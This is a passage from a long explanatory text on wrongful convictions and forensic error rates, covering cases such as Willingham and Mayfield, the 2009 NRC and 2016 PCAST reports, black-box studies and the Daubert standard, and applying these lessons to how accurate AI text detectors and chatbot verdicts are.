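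These results came too late for Cameron Todd Willingham, whose three daughters died in a house fire in Texas in December 1991. Vasquez and a colleague found more than 20 supposed signs of arson, and a jury sentenced Willingham to death. Several fire scientists later concluded that none of the signs showed arson, one of them in a report that reached the state before it executed Willingham in 2004. A mistaken finding of arson can be worse than naming the wrong culprit, because there may have been no crime. Investigators were also worse at other parts of the job than they supposed. In a 2005 exercise, 53 of them looked at a room that had burned for about two minutes after flashover, and only three correctly identified the quarter of the room where the fire had started. Random guessing would have produced about 13 right answers.

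Bullet-lead comparison failed in a different way, because its measurements were good. FBI chemists measured traces of elements such as antimony and arsenic in a bullet from a crime scene and in cartridges from a suspect's home. If the amounts matched, examiners sometimes testified that the bullets came from the same box. But in 2004 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, found that a single batch of lead could yield between 12,000 and 35 million small bullets with indistinguishable composition. The link that failed in Kane's chain of inferences was therefore the one from the bullet's chemistry to a particular box. The FBI abandoned the technique in 2005, after using it in about 2,500 cases.

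### The Mayfield error

Fingerprint comparison is a much better method, and later tests showed that trained examiners seldom match a print to the wrong person. But the FBI made that mistake in 2004 while investigating the March 11 bombings of commuter trains in Madrid, which killed about 190 people. Spanish police had found a print on a bag of detonators, and the FBI searched for it in a database of tens of millions of people. The computer returned 20 candidates, and an examiner decided that the fourth, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, had left the print. Two colleagues agreed, as did an independent expert whom a court later appointed to check the match on Mayfield's behalf.

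Spanish police told the FBI in April that their own comparison was negative. The FBI stood by its result, and agents arrested Mayfield on May 6. Two weeks later the Spanish police identified an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, as the source of the print. A judge released Mayfield, the FBI apologised, and the government eventually paid him $2 million.

The Justice Department's inspector general found that Mayfield's print was unusually similar to the one from Madrid. The similarity was partly a result of the search, since a computer had looked through millions of people's prints for the closest ones. A face recognition search in Detroit misidentified Robert Williams in the same way. After studying Mayfield's clear print, the FBI examiners also began to see its details in the blurred one, and they found excuses for the differences. The examiner who verified the match already knew the first examiner's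 conclusion, so the agreement added little independent support.

Mayfield had converted to Islam and had once represented, in a custody case, a man convicted of terrorism offences. The examiners did not know this when they made the match, but the inspector general thought that learning it later had probably made them slower to reconsider. A well-founded method can therefore fail in a particular case because of how people apply it, and its good average record may make them less willing to listen to anyone who disagrees.

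### The 2009 report and what has changed

Congress asked the National Academies to examine the whole field, and in February 2009 another National Research Council committee published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. The committee concluded that, except for nuclear DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. It still thought fingerprints could plausibly identify people, but rejected claims that the method is infallible. It found no adequate evidence that hair microscopy alone could identify a person, and noted that researchers had disproved many of the old signs of arson.

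The committee's main proposal was an independent federal institute to fund research and set standards, but Congress has not created one. A National Commission on Forensic Science advised the Justice Department from 2013 until the department let it lapse in 2017. Since 2014 NIST has run committees that draft standards for individual disciplines. It also reviews the scientific foundations of some methods, including bite mark analysis, and describes these reviews as a response to a need that the 2009 report identified. In 2016 a council of presidential advisers asked which methods had measured error rates.

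Laboratories have changed more than the institutions above them. The Justice Department now tells its own examiners not to claim that a method is infallible or that a print can come from only one person. Texas and California have made it easier for prisoners to challenge a conviction when the science behind it has changed. The share of public forensic laboratories with professional accreditation rose from 70% in 2002 to 88% in 2014, according to LaPorte's *Wrongful Convictions and DNA Exonerations* (2018). But accreditation mainly checks whether a laboratory follows its procedures, so it would not have helped much with hair comparison, where the accepted way of testifying was wrong. Most public laboratories still belong to law-enforcement agencies, which the 2009 committee wanted to change.

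### How DNA made the mistakes visible

A wrongful-outcome record is a systematic collection of decisions later shown to be wrong, with the evidence that led to them. Researchers have compiled lists of wrongful convictions in the United States since the 1940s, but sceptics could always argue that someone on the list was guilty after all. DNA testing made that much harder to argue. If a stranger raped a woman and the semen on her clothes came from someone other than the prisoner, the prisoner was almost certainly innocent, whatever a witness or hair examiner had said at the trial. The test supplied ground truth independent of the evidence under suspicion, and often it also identified the culprit. The Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States (1989–2020)* counts 165 actual assailants, who were later convicted of 154 further violent crimes.

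The lawyers Barry Scheck and Peter Neufeld started the Innocence Project in 1992 to get DNA tests for prisoners. The first official list of DNA exonerations, from 1996, had 28 cases, and by early 2020 the project had counted 375. The National Registry of Exonerations opened in 2012. It covers exonerations since 1989 by any means, such as a new alibi or a withdrawn accusation, and announced its 3,750th case in November 2025 (National Registry of Exonerations, 2025).

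LaPorte noticed that, for the same 342 DNA exonerations, the Innocence Project found that forensic evidence had contributed to 46% of the wrongful convictions, while the registry found 39%. *The Contribution of Forensic and Expert Evidence to DNA Exoneration Cases* (Cole, Meterko and colleagues, 2022) describes how the two organisations then spent five years reconciling their files. They started with 46 disputed cases and decided that forensic evidence had contributed to 39 of them. Most changes came from new information about the cases, and some came from a broader definition of forensic evidence, which now includes lie detection and dog scents. The final share was half of the 375 DNA exonerations. Among exonerations without DNA it was 18%, partly because many of those cases involved no forensic evidence.

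By April 2026, the National Registry of Exonerations (2026) had recorded 97 exonerations for 2025, of which 39, or 40%, involved false or misleading forensic evidence. For 2024, it had recorded 44 out of 158, or 28%. The share rose although the number fell, because other exonerations fell more sharply. The figures do not measure the quality of forensic work in 2025, because exonerations can come decades after conviction. A Pennsylvania jury first convicted Subramanyam Vedam, one of the 39, of murder in 1983, and he spent more than 40 years in prison. His lawyers uncovered mistakes in an expert's analysis of the victim's bullet wounds.

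### What Morgan found in 732 cases

The category "false or misleading forensic evidence" includes problems ranging from unsound techniques to lies about sound ones. Morgan's *Forensic Testimony Archaeology* (2023), a study for the US National Institute of Justice, separated these problems in 732 cases that the registry had placed in the category, which included 1,391 forensic examinations in 34 disciplines. It coded misleading reports, wrong matches or classifications, misleading testimony, mistakes by lawyers and judges, and failures to collect or disclose evidence. The table gives some of the results from the National Institute of Justice's *The Impact of False or Misleading Forensic Evidence on Wrongful Convictions* (2023).

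| Discipline | Examinations | Any forensic error in the case | Wrong match or classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug tests | 130 | 100% | 100% |
| Bite marks | 44 | 77% | 73% |
| Fire investigation | 45 | 78% | 38% |
| Hair comparison | 143 | 59% | 20% |
| Fingerprints | 87 | 46% | 18% |
| DNA | 64 | 64% | 14% |

The errors had different causes in different disciplines. Almost all the fingerprint errors involved fraud or uncertified examiners who broke basic rules. The bite-mark examiners were nearly always outside consultants who worked without laboratory supervision. In hair comparison, most of the misleading testimony met the standards of its time. The DNA errors often came from early methods or from samples containing several people's DNA. Replacing a technique would solve only some of these problems, and Morgan estimated that better technology or better standards might have prevented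 about half of the wrongful convictions.

Drug testing is the closest parallel to an AI detector in a school. Of the 130 errors, 129 came from kits that police officers use in the street, in which a chemical changes colour if a substance might be a drug. A laboratory is supposed to confirm the kit's result. But in Harris County, Texas, scores of people pleaded guilty before the laboratory had finished. It then found that the substances were not illegal drugs, and courts cleared nearly 140 defendants over about four years. The first check was treated as final, just as a detector's flag is when a teacher fails a student without looking any further. The mistakes came to light only because the laboratory kept testing after the guilty pleas.

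### What the record cannot show

None of Morgan's percentages is an error rate for a discipline. The study began with convictions that had already turned out to be wrong and already carried a label for bad forensic evidence. The 18% for fingerprints says nothing about how often examiners make mistakes in the far larger number of cases that nobody has reopened. To calculate that, researchers would need

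share of uses that go wrong = known mistakes / (number of uses × chance that a mistake comes to light),

and an exoneration list supplies only the known mistakes. Suppose examiners use one technique 100,000 times and a tenth of its mistakes come to light, while they use another 1,000 times and only a hundredth of its mistakes do. If the list contains 20 mistakes for the first technique and 5 for the second, the first looks worse. But it goes wrong in 0.2% of uses, and the second in 50%.

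The chance of discovering a wrongful conviction varies greatly by crime. A DNA exoneration requires biological material that clearly came from the culprit, was not properly tested before the trial, and was kept. Rape cases often meet these conditions, but arson cases seldom do. Money also matters, because DNA testing costs between $5,000 and $50,000 per case, according to the Innocence Project's *Explore the Numbers*, and the organization has received more than 65,600 letters from prisoners.

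These conditions can produce false trends. LaPorte found that 83% of the DNA exonerations involving forensic evidence came from convictions before 1991, and suggested that accreditation might have helped to reduce later errors. Cole and colleagues showed that DNA exonerations are rarer for recent convictions in general, because police now test the DNA before charging anyone. Among all exonerations involving forensic evidence, only 37% of the convictions were from before 1991, and 38% were from after 2000. Convictions of this kind also take more than 13 years to overturn, on average, which makes recent years look better than they are.

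The National Registry of Exonerations also requires that an authority have cleared the person after new evidence of innocence emerged, according to its *Interpreting Registry Data*. Texas has never cleared Willingham, so he is not listed. The registry leaves out guilty people who went free because an examiner wrongly ruled them out, so a method could make that mistake constantly without adding a case.

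Finding a forensic error in a wrongful conviction does not prove that the error caused it. LaPorte looked at 133 DNA exonerations with faulty forensic evidence and found that it was the only listed factor in three. The others also involved another factor, such as a mistaken eyewitness or a false confession, so the jury might have convicted anyway. The errors may not be independent, since an examiner who knows that a suspect has confessed may be more likely to see a match. Jon Gould and colleagues compared innocent people who were convicted with innocent people whose cases ended in dismissal or acquittal. They found that misinterpreted forensic evidence was one of ten factors that distinguished the wrongful convictions. This comparison is stronger evidence that forensic errors matter than a count of convictions alone.

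Figures about experts' credentials also need a comparison. In a registry study of death investigations, board-certified pathologists had taken part in 61% of the wrongful-conviction cases, according to UC Irvine. Certification does not prevent all mistakes, but it may still reduce them. If certified pathologists handled 80% of all such investigations, for example, 61% of the wrongful-conviction cases would be less than their share.

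Despite these limits, the record revealed errors that casework had hidden for decades. One case like Krone's is enough to refute a claim that a method cannot be wrong, and several cases with the same kind of mistake show researchers what to test. Before DNA testing, examiners could cite the small number of known errors as evidence of accuracy, even though almost nobody had been able to detect errors.

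### Is there such a record for AI?

AI-backed judgments have only a partial equivalent. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects reports of harm and near harm involving AI systems, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. Robert Williams's arrest is in the first of these. It could not be in the exoneration registry, because the case against him collapsed before any conviction. (The registry does note when a database search first led police to an innocent person, so a conviction that began with face recognition could appear there.)

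Both AI collections rely heavily on journalists, who are more likely to hear about a prizewinning novelist than about a student who loses ten marks. For a false verdict from a private chat to be recorded as an incident, the person it harms must first learn that a chatbot was involved. A lawsuit made ChatGPT's answers about the humanities grants public, but someone whose partner leaves after a chatbot's diagnosis of gaslighting may never hear about the conversation. The chatbot company may have a copy, but it does not know whether the diagnosis was right or what the user did next.

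Someone must then show that the AI system's verdict was wrong, and they seldom have evidence as conclusive as a DNA test. A dated draft can clear some accused writers, and an original photograph can show that a copy was altered. But later evidence may never settle what a partner's motives were, or whether something belongs in an undefined category such as DEI.

Records of mistakes grow quickly when the mistakes are easy to prove and someone has a reason to look for them. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases in which people relied on material that an AI had invented, mostly citations of judgments that do not exist. It had more than 500 cases by the end of 2025. The opposing lawyer wants to find such a mistake, anyone can look up a citation, and the judge often describes the problem in a public ruling. When a student is accused of using AI, no opposing lawyer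 checks the detector, and schools usually keep disciplinary decisions confidential. The four student complaints that the reviewing body for England and Wales published in 2025 are a start, but they leave out students who did not complain.

A future record of AI errors also depends on what people keep now. Laboratories could retest old rape kits because someone had stored them, sometimes for decades. Few people who act on a chatbot's verdict save the exact question, the material they supplied and the model version, which the company may later withdraw. A school that kept every essay it checked, with the students' consent, could run them through a better detector in five years. If it kept only the flagged ones, it might find students it had wrongly accused, but not the AI-written essays the old detector had missed.

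## What an error rate has to show

A list of exonerations can show that a forensic method fails, but not how often it fails. In 2015 President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) what more scientists could do to ensure that forensic evidence is valid. Its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), set out what researchers need to measure before a court relies on a method that links a sample to a source, such as a bullet to a gun.

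### Validity in principle and in the particular case

A method has foundational validity if empirical studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at levels that researchers have measured and that suit the intended use. A method is repeatable if an examiner who sees the same samples again reaches the same result, and reproducible if other examiners reach it too. It is accurate if the results are right both for samples that share a source and for samples that don't. None of this has to hold every time, as long as researchers know how often it does. PCAST thought a reliable method's false positive rate should certainly be below 5%, and perhaps considerably lower.

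Validity as applied concerns the case at hand. The examiner must have shown in tests that they can use the method, must have used it properly, and must not claim more than the studies support. A breathalyser can pass all of NHTSA's tests and still give a misleading reading if a police officer uses it wrongly.

A laboratory that analyses one person's DNA follows precisely defined steps, and researchers can test each step. Fingerprint examiners use their own judgment about which details to compare and how much similarity is enough. PCAST concluded that researchers can validate such subjective methods only through black-box studies. In these studies, many examiners judge many pairs of samples with known answers, and the researchers count the mistakes without considering how the examiners reasoned. The samples have to resemble those in real cases, and nobody in contact with the examiners may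 know the answers. The researchers should decide how to analyse the results in advance, have no stake in the outcome and share their data. Several separate groups should reach similar conclusions.

PCAST accepted no substitute for such tests. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the FBI knew of one mistake among 11 million identifications. That figure is right only if the FBI knew of every mistake. Certificates and professional societies do not show accuracy either, since pseudosciences have them too. The routine tests that examiners take may also be easy. The president of the leading American company that supplies them said publicly that "easy tests are favored by the community".

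PCAST found that fingerprint comparison and the analysis of DNA from one or two people had foundational validity, but that bite-mark analysis, hair comparison and the matching of shoeprints to a particular shoe did not. Firearms analysis also fell short, because there was only one well-designed study of it.

### The objections

The Justice Department responded on the day of publication that PCAST had overlooked numerous studies that seemed to meet its criteria. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the department would not adopt PCAST's recommendations about which evidence courts should admit. PCAST then asked the department and others to name the missing studies. Twenty-six parties replied and cited more than 400 papers, most of which PCAST had already read. The department told PCAST in late December that it had no further studies to offer, according to PCAST's addendum (2017).

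Some examiners questioned whether black-box tests were necessary. A committee on fingerprint standards compared forensic science to medicine, where doctors often act on experience without firm evidence. PCAST replied that doctors treat patients with their consent and for their benefit, while the law requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods. A committee that covers hair comparison admitted that nobody knew the method's error rate but denied that this made it less scientific. None of the respondents proposed another way to find out how often examiners are wrong.

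The fingerprint committee also worried that black-box studies would use up the money needed to develop objective methods. PCAST partly agreed. Good black-box studies of fingerprint comparison already existed, so it thought more of them would be less valuable than work on automated methods. But examiners who want to testify with an untested method have to test it first.

TrueAllele is a computer program that estimates whether a person's DNA is present in a mixture from several people. Its developer, Mark Perlin, told PCAST that empirical testing was unnecessary because the program's mathematics made it impossible to implicate someone wrongly. An AI company could raise a similar objection to testing. PCAST was not persuaded by Perlin's argument, because the mathematics relies on assumptions about DNA samples that may be false. In a New York murder case, TrueAllele and a rival program had produced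 different results on whether a sample contained a tiny amount of the defendant's DNA.

The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS, 2018) objected that the PCAST report had no peer review, was not generally accepted and followed no set standards for reviewing the literature, which are the usual complaints about forensic methods. Peer review might well have improved the report, but showing that it had none does not establish an error rate for hair comparison.

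### Fingerprints under test

After the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield to the Madrid bombings, a review committee at its laboratory recommended research into how accurate fingerprint examiners are. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports the study that followed, in which 169 examiners from a range of organisations each received about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Each pair combined a print like those found at crime scenes with a clear print from a known person. For the pairs from different people, the researchers searched a database of more than 58 million people for prints that looked alike. This made the test harder and also more realistic, because a similar search had led the FBI to Mayfield.

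The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, a false positive rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching pairs, and 85% of the examiners did so at least once. Ulery and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two rates to a professional culture that treats a false identification as the more serious error. About seven months later, 75 of the examiners judged some of the pairs again. According to PCAST, they repeated 85% to 90% of their definite answers and made no false identifications.

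No two examiners made the same false identification, so a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would probably have caught all six. The Justice Department wanted to go further and multiply the two examiners' error rates, which at 0.15% each gives about two false identifications in a million. PCAST objected that a difficult pair may mislead both examiners, so only a test of the double check can show how well it works. The same caution applies to asking several chatbots, because they often miss the same fake photographs.

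A study by the Miami-Dade police produced a much higher rate. Its examiners made 42 false identifications among 995 definite answers on prints from different people, or 4.2%. The researchers thought 35 of these were probably clerical errors, and without them the rate would be 0.7%. PCAST counted all 42 because researchers should not drop mistakes after seeing the results. An uncaught clerical error can also send the wrong person to prison.

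PCAST had asked for separate groups to reach similar conclusions, but it approved fingerprint comparison largely on the basis of these two studies, whose error rates differ by a factor of about 25. Validity seems better judged as a matter of degree. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, an article from August 2025, takes this approach and compares fingerprint examination with eyewitness identification, whose validity depends on how the police collect and interpret a witness's memory. Fingerprint procedures also vary. Some examiners require eight or twelve matching details and others set no number, so an average error rate across all of them may not apply to any one laboratory.

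### What to do with "inconclusive"

Firearms examiners compare the marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. In four early studies, they gave two wrong answers out of more than 10,000. But the right gun was always among the candidates, so an examiner could succeed by choosing the closest match. When the Ames Laboratory, a federal research centre, tested 218 examiners without this help, they made 22 false identifications in 2,178 comparisons of marks from different guns and answered "inconclusive" in another 735.

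The FBI then ran a larger study, reported in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022). It was deliberately difficult, using guns mostly made one after another and steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly. In 2,842 of the bullet comparisons, the questioned bullet had not been fired from the gun being compared. The 173 examiners correctly eliminated that gun 961 times, wrongly identified it 20 times and answered "inconclusive" 1,861 times.

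The false positive rate depends on how the 1,861 inconclusive answers are counted. The table shows three ways to calculate it. It also shows all three for the FBI's fingerprint study, using the 455 inconclusive answers that *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) lists.

| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Bullets | Fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Not an error, but part of the total | 20/2,842 = 0.7% | 6/4,083 = 0.15% |
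| Left out | 20/981 = 2.0% | 6/3,628 = 0.17% |
| An error | 1,881/2,842 = 66% | 461/4,083 = 11% |

Monson and colleagues defend the calculation in the top row. An inconclusive answer makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet, so it cannot be false, and a damaged bullet may not carry enough marks for a definite answer. But an examiner who always answered "inconclusive" would then have an error rate of zero. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) observes that studies almost always count these answers as correct. PCAST prefers to leave them out of the calculation, and gives the example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive results and 10 false positives in 1,000 tests. The top row's calculation would give it an error rate of 1%, although every definite answer was wrong.

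Other researchers count an inconclusive answer as a failure of the method, though not of the examiner, when the testers know the true answer. That is too harsh if the bullet really did not carry enough information. A panel of experts cannot safely settle whether it did, because the panel can be wrong. Monson and colleagues cite a palm print study in which the consensus was wrong in 36 of the 45 cases where one examiner identified a person whom the consensus excluded.

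A juror who hears that an examiner identified the defendant's gun needs a likelihood ratio, which requires the results for matching bullets as well. The examiners identified 76.6% of matching bullets and 0.70% of bullets from a different gun, so an identification was about 109 times as probable if the gun had fired the bullet. Leaving out the inconclusive answers on both sides gives a ratio of only 47. This is too low because it doesn't account for the examiners giving definite answers for 80% of the matching bullets but only 35% of the others. The top row's calculation is therefore better than PCAST's for this purpose. Inconclusive answers were about three times as common for bullets from a different gun, so they are mild evidence in the defendant's favour.

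All this assumes that examiners answer "inconclusive" as readily in a real case as in a test. They might be more cautious when they know researchers are counting their mistakes. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* points out that little is known about how much similarity examiners require in real cases. If they require less when the other evidence seems strong, innocent suspects face a greater risk than the studies indicate.

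The volunteers may also have been better than average. In the FBI study, 256 examiners expressed interest but only 173 took part, and they did not all complete the same number of comparisons. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* addresses missing answers. If struggling examiners are more likely to drop out or skip difficult items, the published rate will be too low. Error rates also varied widely among those who took part. About 80% made no mistakes with bullets, while one examiner wrongly matched 4 of 18 bullets from different guns. An average therefore cannot establish validity as applied, which requires a test of the particular examiner.

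False eliminations have received less attention. *The Neglected Error* (2024) argues that researchers should validate eliminations as well as identifications. A wrong elimination can free a guilty person, but it can also incriminate an innocent one. If only two guns could have fired the bullet, wrongly ruling out one implicates the other.

### What zero mistakes can show

A study with no mistakes does not prove that the error rate is zero. If a method wrongly flags a share *p* of human texts, and the results are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

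(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

With no mistakes in 100 tests, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. With no mistakes in ten tests, it could be as high as 26%. (The shortcut, 3/*n*, gives 30% here because *n* is small.) If the true rate were above the bound in either case, a result with no mistakes would happen less than one time in twenty.

In the tests of AI detection by Desai and colleagues, Pangram wrongly flagged none of 9,687 human texts and Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one. The upper bound on Pangram's error rate is 3/9,687, or about 0.03%. With one error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the bound for Gemini is about 0.05%. A difference of one error is far too small to show which system is better.

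Gemini flagged about four of the 812 recent news articles that Pangram had rated human. If Pangram was right about all four, the upper bound on Gemini's error rate for these articles is about 1.1%.

The bounds also assume that each text is a separate trial. Twenty of the 22 false identifications in the Ames study came from five examiners, and mistakes about texts may cluster too, for example by author or genre. A thousand essays from one school provide less information about schools in general than one essay from each of a thousand schools. If a company tries ten systems on the same texts and advertises the one with the fewest mistakes, part of that system's success is probably luck. The company can check by testing that system again on new texts.

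### From a rate to one disputed story

Suppose a literary prize has 7,806 stories among its entries that were written without any help from AI, and the organisers run them all through a detector. On average, the detector would wrongly flag about one of these stories at a false positive rate of 0.01%, about two at 0.03%, and about 39 at 0.5%. Even at 0.01%, there is about a 54% chance that it flags at least one honest writer.

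The chance that a flagged writer is honest depends on how many other entries are AI-written, so these numbers alone do not show it. The table gives the expected share of flagged stories that people wrote, assuming the detector catches 97% of AI-written stories.

| AI-written entries, in addition to the 7,806 | False positive rate 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 19% | 80% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 2.4% | 29% |
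| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 4% |

The same flag could therefore be almost certainly right or probably wrong. The organisers can't tell which from the total number of flags, because the total fits more than one explanation. Suppose the detector flags 136 of 7,906 entries. That total could come from 100 AI-written stories and a false positive rate of 0.5%, which would mean 29% of the flagged writers are innocent. It could also come from 139 AI-written stories and a rate of 0.01%, which would mean fewer than 1% are.

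Even if the organisers knew the right cell of the table, it would give only an average for all the flagged stories. A writer with convincing dated drafts is more likely to be innocent than the average flagged writer, and one who has admitted using a chatbot is less likely. Each of the 2026 prize disputes concerned one story with its own evidence, so a false positive rate alone could not have settled any of them.

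Changing the detector's threshold, the score at which it flags a story, does not remove the problem. The National Research Council illustrated this in a 2003 review of polygraph tests for the Department of Energy, which wanted to find spies at its nuclear weapons laboratories. The council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a fairly accurate polygraph with two possible thresholds.

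| | Threshold that catches most spies | Threshold that spares most other employees |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Other employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Other employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the first threshold, the laboratories would have to investigate about 200 loyal employees for every spy they caught. With the second, they would investigate only about 20, but most of the spies would pass. The council concluded that neither choice was acceptable for screening staff. A more accurate test would offer a better trade-off, and today's best AI detectors are far more accurate than this polygraph. But someone still has to decide how many innocent people it is acceptable to flag to catch one more offender.

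### When a rate carries over to a new case

*Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* criticises researchers who assume that a well-designed study gives the error rate of a whole discipline. The rate applies to the conditions of the test, so a user has to check how closely a new case matches them. The table compares the conditions in the tests by Desai and colleagues with those that might apply when readers question a prizewinning story.

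| Condition | Test | Disputed story |
|---|---|---|
| Population | English texts of several kinds from public collections | Literary fiction, perhaps from a region with few texts in the collections |
| Text length | 751 words on average | Often several thousand words |
| Prompt | One fixed prompt that asks for quotations and reasons | Whatever the user typed |
| Threshold | An estimated AI share of at least 0.5 | Perhaps a phrase such as "almost certainly" |
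| Model version | Recorded | Often unknown |
| Selection of cases | Texts already in the collections | A story that somebody found suspicious |

A mismatch does not always raise the error rate. A long story gives a model more evidence than a short one, so the model's verdict may well be more accurate. But a 150-word cover letter gives it less, and the average error rate for the whole collection does not show how much the shorter length matters. Researchers can show this by reporting errors separately for short and long texts.

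The prompt and the model can greatly affect the error rate. Asking for an explanation raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on the ideas in one group of texts by more than 10 percentage points. With the same prompt and small sample, Claude Fable 5.2 judged the prose of every fully human text correctly, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called about 14% of it AI-written. When the researchers changed the years in 190 documents to 2026, 29 of DeepSeek's verdicts on the ideas changed from human to AI, while the leading models' verdicts hardly changed. A school that reads about an accurate chatbot and then uses a cheaper one cannot assume that the published error rate applies.

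The easiest condition to overlook is how a case comes to be tested. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 human stories, and readers suspect 100 of those 10,000 because the prose sounds like a chatbot's. The wrongly flagged story may well be among the 100, since the same features may trigger both the readers' suspicion and the flag. If so, the false positive rate among the suspected human stories is one in 100, and a flag on a story that readers already suspect is much weaker evidence than the published rate implies.

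The FBI's fingerprint researchers dealt with this problem by choosing prints from different people that looked alike. Researchers could do the same for AI detection by collecting stories from before 2022 that readers mistake for AI writing and counting how many the detector flags.

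## How courts decide whether a technique may be used as evidence

PCAST could recommend what researchers should measure, but it had no power over trials. In an American court, the judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury may hear it. The jury then decides how much weight to give it. Three federal cases shaped how judges handle experts, and in all three the courts excluded the disputed testimony. Under the same standards, courts also admitted a good deal of weak forensic evidence.

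### From general acceptance to reliability

James Frye went on trial in Washington, D.C., in 1922 for murdering a doctor. He had confessed and then withdrawn the confession. The psychologist William Marston had questioned him while measuring his blood pressure, using a forerunner of the polygraph, and was ready to testify that Frye was telling the truth. The trial judge refused to allow the testimony, and an appeals court agreed in 1923. It held that a scientific technique may be used as evidence only if it has "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs".

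The Frye test spares judges from evaluating the science themselves, but the result depends on which specialists they consult. Psychologists and physiologists had not accepted Marston's test, but a judge who consulted only hair examiners would have found general acceptance of hair comparison. The Frye test can also keep out a sound new method until enough specialists accept it.

The Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in 1975. Rule 702, which covers expert testimony, did not mention general acceptance. In 1993 the Supreme Court decided in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* that the rules had replaced the Frye test in federal courts. The case concerned two children with serious birth defects whose mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The plaintiffs' eight experts relied on animal experiments, comparisons of chemical structure and new analyses of old data. Merrell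 Dow pointed to more than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, none of which found that the drug caused malformations.

The Supreme Court told judges to check that an expert's testimony rests on a reliable foundation and fits the question in the case. It suggested five things to consider:

1. whether the technique can be tested, and whether anyone has tested it
2. whether other scientists have reviewed it and the results have been published
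3. its known or potential rate of error
4. whether standards control how people use it
5. whether the relevant specialists generally accept it

A lower court then applied the new standard and excluded the families' experts.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this duty to experts who rely on experience. The case arose after a tyre blew out on Patrick Carmichael's minivan and a passenger died. The family's expert inspected the tyre by eye and touch, and reasoned that a tyre with fewer than two of four signs of misuse must have failed because of a defect. The Supreme Court held that the Daubert standard applies to all experts, not only to scientists as the family had argued, and that the trial judge had been entitled to exclude the expert's testimony. The ruling clearly covered fingerprint and firearms examiners, whose conclusions depend on trained judgment. It also let judges choose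 which of the five factors to use. An appeals court can overturn a judge's decision only if the judge abused this discretion, so two judges can reach opposite conclusions about the same technique and both be upheld.

Rule 702 has included a reliability requirement since 2000, and its current wording dates from December 2023. The side that offers an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The last two requirements roughly match PCAST's foundational validity and validity as applied. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight and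 leaving them to the jury. "More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that the method is reliable, not how often the method must be right.

Most states now follow Daubert or something similar, but several, including New York and Washington, still use the Frye test.

### A chatbot's verdict under the five factors

Suppose the anonymous letter about a company's accounts contained a threat, and prosecutors charge Ana with sending it. An expert gives a chatbot the letter and a dozen of Ana's emails, and the chatbot replies that she almost certainly wrote the letter. The expert wants to tell the jury the chatbot's answer.

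Someone could test the method on similar letters by Ana and her colleagues. But Desai and colleagues tested a different task, naming an author without any samples of that person's writing. A judge should not treat success at that task as proof that the chatbot can compare a letter with a dozen emails.

Publication helps mainly because it lets other researchers look for mistakes. The experiments on naming authors appeared in November 2026, so critics have had only a few weeks to do that. Even a paper that survives years of criticism supports only the claims that were tested, and nobody has published anything about using a chatbot on letters like this one.

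To assess the error rate, the jury needs to know how often the chatbot says "almost certainly" about letters the suspect wrote and how often it says so about letters by other people, which are the two parts of a likelihood ratio. The expert would badly mislead the jury by instead borrowing a figure from the existing studies, such as the 0.3% of Claude Fable 5.2's answers that were highly confident and wrong, because Fable could have named anyone in the world, whereas the prosecutors named Ana in their question.

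There are no accepted standards for which model to use, how to word the question or how many times to ask it. These choices matter, since merely asking Fable for a best guess produced many more names, nearly all of them wrong. An expert could keep rewording the question until the chatbot accused Ana, and a jury that saw only the last reply would not know about the earlier attempts.

General acceptance depends, as it did under Frye, on which specialists the court counts as the field. Many AI researchers would agree that the best models can recognise some authors, but forensic linguists have asked for measured error rates before courts rely on such methods. A judge who asks whether specialists accept this particular procedure for this kind of letter would have to conclude that they do not, because hardly anyone has tried it.

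A careful judge would therefore exclude the testimony. The five factors don't rule out chatbots as such, though, and a prosecutor who had fixed the prompt, recorded the model version and tested it on a few hundred letters would have a much better argument. The same factors, applied just as carefully, should have excluded most bite-mark and hair testimony.

### Why weak forensic methods got through

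Courts accepted bite-mark evidence partly because earlier courts had. In 1975 a California court allowed three dentists to testify that a defendant's teeth matched an unusually deep and clear bite on a murder victim's nose, although the dentists acknowledged that there was no established science of identifying people from bite marks. Later courts cited the decision when they admitted evidence about much poorer marks. Once enough courts had done this, a judge could treat the method as settled without looking at any research, and a lawyer who objected had to explain why so many judges had been wrong.

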